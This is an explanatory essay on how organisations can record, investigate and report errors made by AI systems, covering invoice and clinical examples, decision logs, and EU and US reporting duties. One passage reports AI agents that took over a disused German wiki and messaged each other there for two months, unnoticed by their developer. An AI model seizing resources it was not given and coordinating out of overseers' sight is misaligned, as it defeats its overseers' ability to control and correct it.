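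In a well-known example from January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to delete data from a backup database server but deleted it from the live one. GitLab lost about six hours of data. It published a review that did not name the engineer. The review identified two problems that firing the engineer would not have fixed. One type of backup had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and the emails meant to warn staff had never arrived.

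The evidence that such reviews reduce failures is thin. Google's surveys of software teams link a culture of learning from failure to better performance, but they rely on people's own ratings, and successful teams may find it easier to be forgiving. There seems to be no controlled trial.

Engineers have an advantage over hospitals in the later steps because they can often recreate a fault on a test system, apply the fix and confirm that the fault has gone. A blameless review doesn't have to excuse everything. If reviewers find sabotage, the company can deal with it separately.

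### What AI adds

A fault in an AI can affect every similar payment, whereas a clerk's slip affects only one. Suppose the AI misreads 50 invoices in a month, all with the same layout, and 25 clerks share the work. Each clerk sees only two of the errors on average. If the clerks notice 60% of the errors and report 20% of those, the employer gets six reports and may treat them as unrelated typing errors. If the employer recognises the pattern, it can search its records for every invoice with that layout and find the 20 wrong payments that nobody noticed.

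Staff may not know that an AI was involved. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Nicoleta Economou, who leads AI oversight at Duke Health in North Carolina, says hospitals often cannot link a safety event to a particular AI system. Duke, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a box to its safety report form for staff to indicate that an AI or algorithm was involved. It has also opened an inbox for non-safety problems and is including clinicians who understand AI in some reviews.

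MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area, has a similar option on its form. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, calls it "a weak solution", because staff may blame something else for an error that an AI caused. They may also miss the error. Ratwani describes simulations in which 75% of physicians failed to catch an error in an AI's draft message to a patient. MedStar also plans to test its AI tools regularly, which can find faults that staff have not noticed.

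The model may also have changed by the time someone investigates. If the developer updated it last week, the same invoice may now produce the right amount, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the clerk mistyped it. Even an unchanged language model can give different answers to the same input. If a fault appears in 10% of attempts, an investigator needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9^29).

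### What to record

For these reasons, the software should save the details of each decision when the operator makes it. A useful record of the £48,000 payment would contain:

| Item | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and instructions | The version in use that day, with its prompt and settings | Finding other cases and repeating the test |
| Input | The supplier's invoice, as the AI received it | Checking whether the invoice or the AI was wrong |
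| Output | A draft payment of £48,000 | Separating the AI's error from the clerk's |
| What the operator saw | The amount and an "approve" button, with the invoice two clicks away | Judging whether the clerk could have noticed |
| Time available | 200 drafts in an eight-hour shift | Judging whether a proper check was possible |
| Operator's decision | Approved without changes | Measuring how often clerks follow or override the AI |

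The record should also include what happened afterwards, such as whether the supplier returned the money. It needs to cover correct payments as well as wrong ones. Finding that 90% of the clerks who made an error had not opened the invoice means little if 90% of the clerks who made no error hadn't opened it either.

These records can contain patients' notes or customers' account details, so the organisation has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. It could keep full records for a few months, and after that keep only a random sample and any connected to a reported error.

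### Who has to be told

No single authority collects reports of AI errors in healthcare or finance. In the United States, hospitals have 10 working days to report a death linked to a medical device to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the agency. Doctors can also report voluntarily. These rules cover AI that counts as a medical device, but software that only drafts clinical notes usually does not. Staff mainly report errors in that software through the hospital's own reporting system and complaints to the supplier.

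Banks have to report serious technology failures, whether or not AI is involved. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required this since January 2025. American banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of an incident that seriously disrupts their operations. An AI failure that stopped thousands of customers from making payments could qualify, but a single misread invoice would not.

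Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since other EU rules already require manufacturers to report physical harm.

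The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, a date the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 did not change. But the regulation postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, along with the oversight duties, until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, the reporting duty appears to have no systems to apply to, and the law firm Pinsent Masons counts it among the delayed duties.

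Systems already on sale before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission published draft guidance on the duty in September 2025 but had still not published the final version in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

A different duty already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a report about AI agents that took over a disused website and exchanged messages on it for two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, not OpenAI or the AI Office. Nobody has demonstrated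 any harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed.

These duties fall mainly on developers and concern serious incidents. The clerk who catches a £48,000 error before approving it has no regulator to tell, so the employer has to collect reports of near misses itself.

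### Under-reporting, lawsuits and monitoring

Even a well-run reporting system misses most errors that people don't notice or don't think worth reporting, so the organisation should estimate its error rate from random audits instead of reports. Reports are much better at revealing kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for, and one good report can be enough to find a fault that has affected hundreds of payments.

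Managers may also worry that a written report will help someone sue them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant can still use the facts. American law gives hospitals stronger protection. If they send safety reports to a registered patient safety organisation, courts generally cannot use those reports in a lawsuit, though the patient's medical record remains available. This seems a fair compromise, because the hospital can discuss its weaknesses openly without hiding what happened to the patient.

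Contracts can discourage suppliers from fixing problems. Ratwani says that suppliers of electronic health records typically include contract clauses that make the hospital liable, and he sees the same happening with AI. A hospital can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to investigate reported errors, preserve old model versions and warn other customers about the same fault.

The objection from staff is harder to answer. A record can protect a clerk by showing that they had 2.4 minutes for each draft, but it can also show that they spent 11 seconds on the draft that went wrong. If managers use such records to rank staff by speed or errors, clerks may open every invoice for the required time without reading it, and stop reporting their own mistakes.

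Banning all use of the records would go too far. Penda's managers showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved, and the clinicians improved. An employer could adopt the FAA's distinction between a report and other evidence. If a clerk reports approving a payment without opening the invoice, the employer would use the report only to fix the process, unless it revealed fraud or recklessness. If an audit that staff knew about found the same shortcut, the usual small penalty would apply. Staff are more likely to trust this distinction if someone other than the manager who decides the penalties reads the reports.
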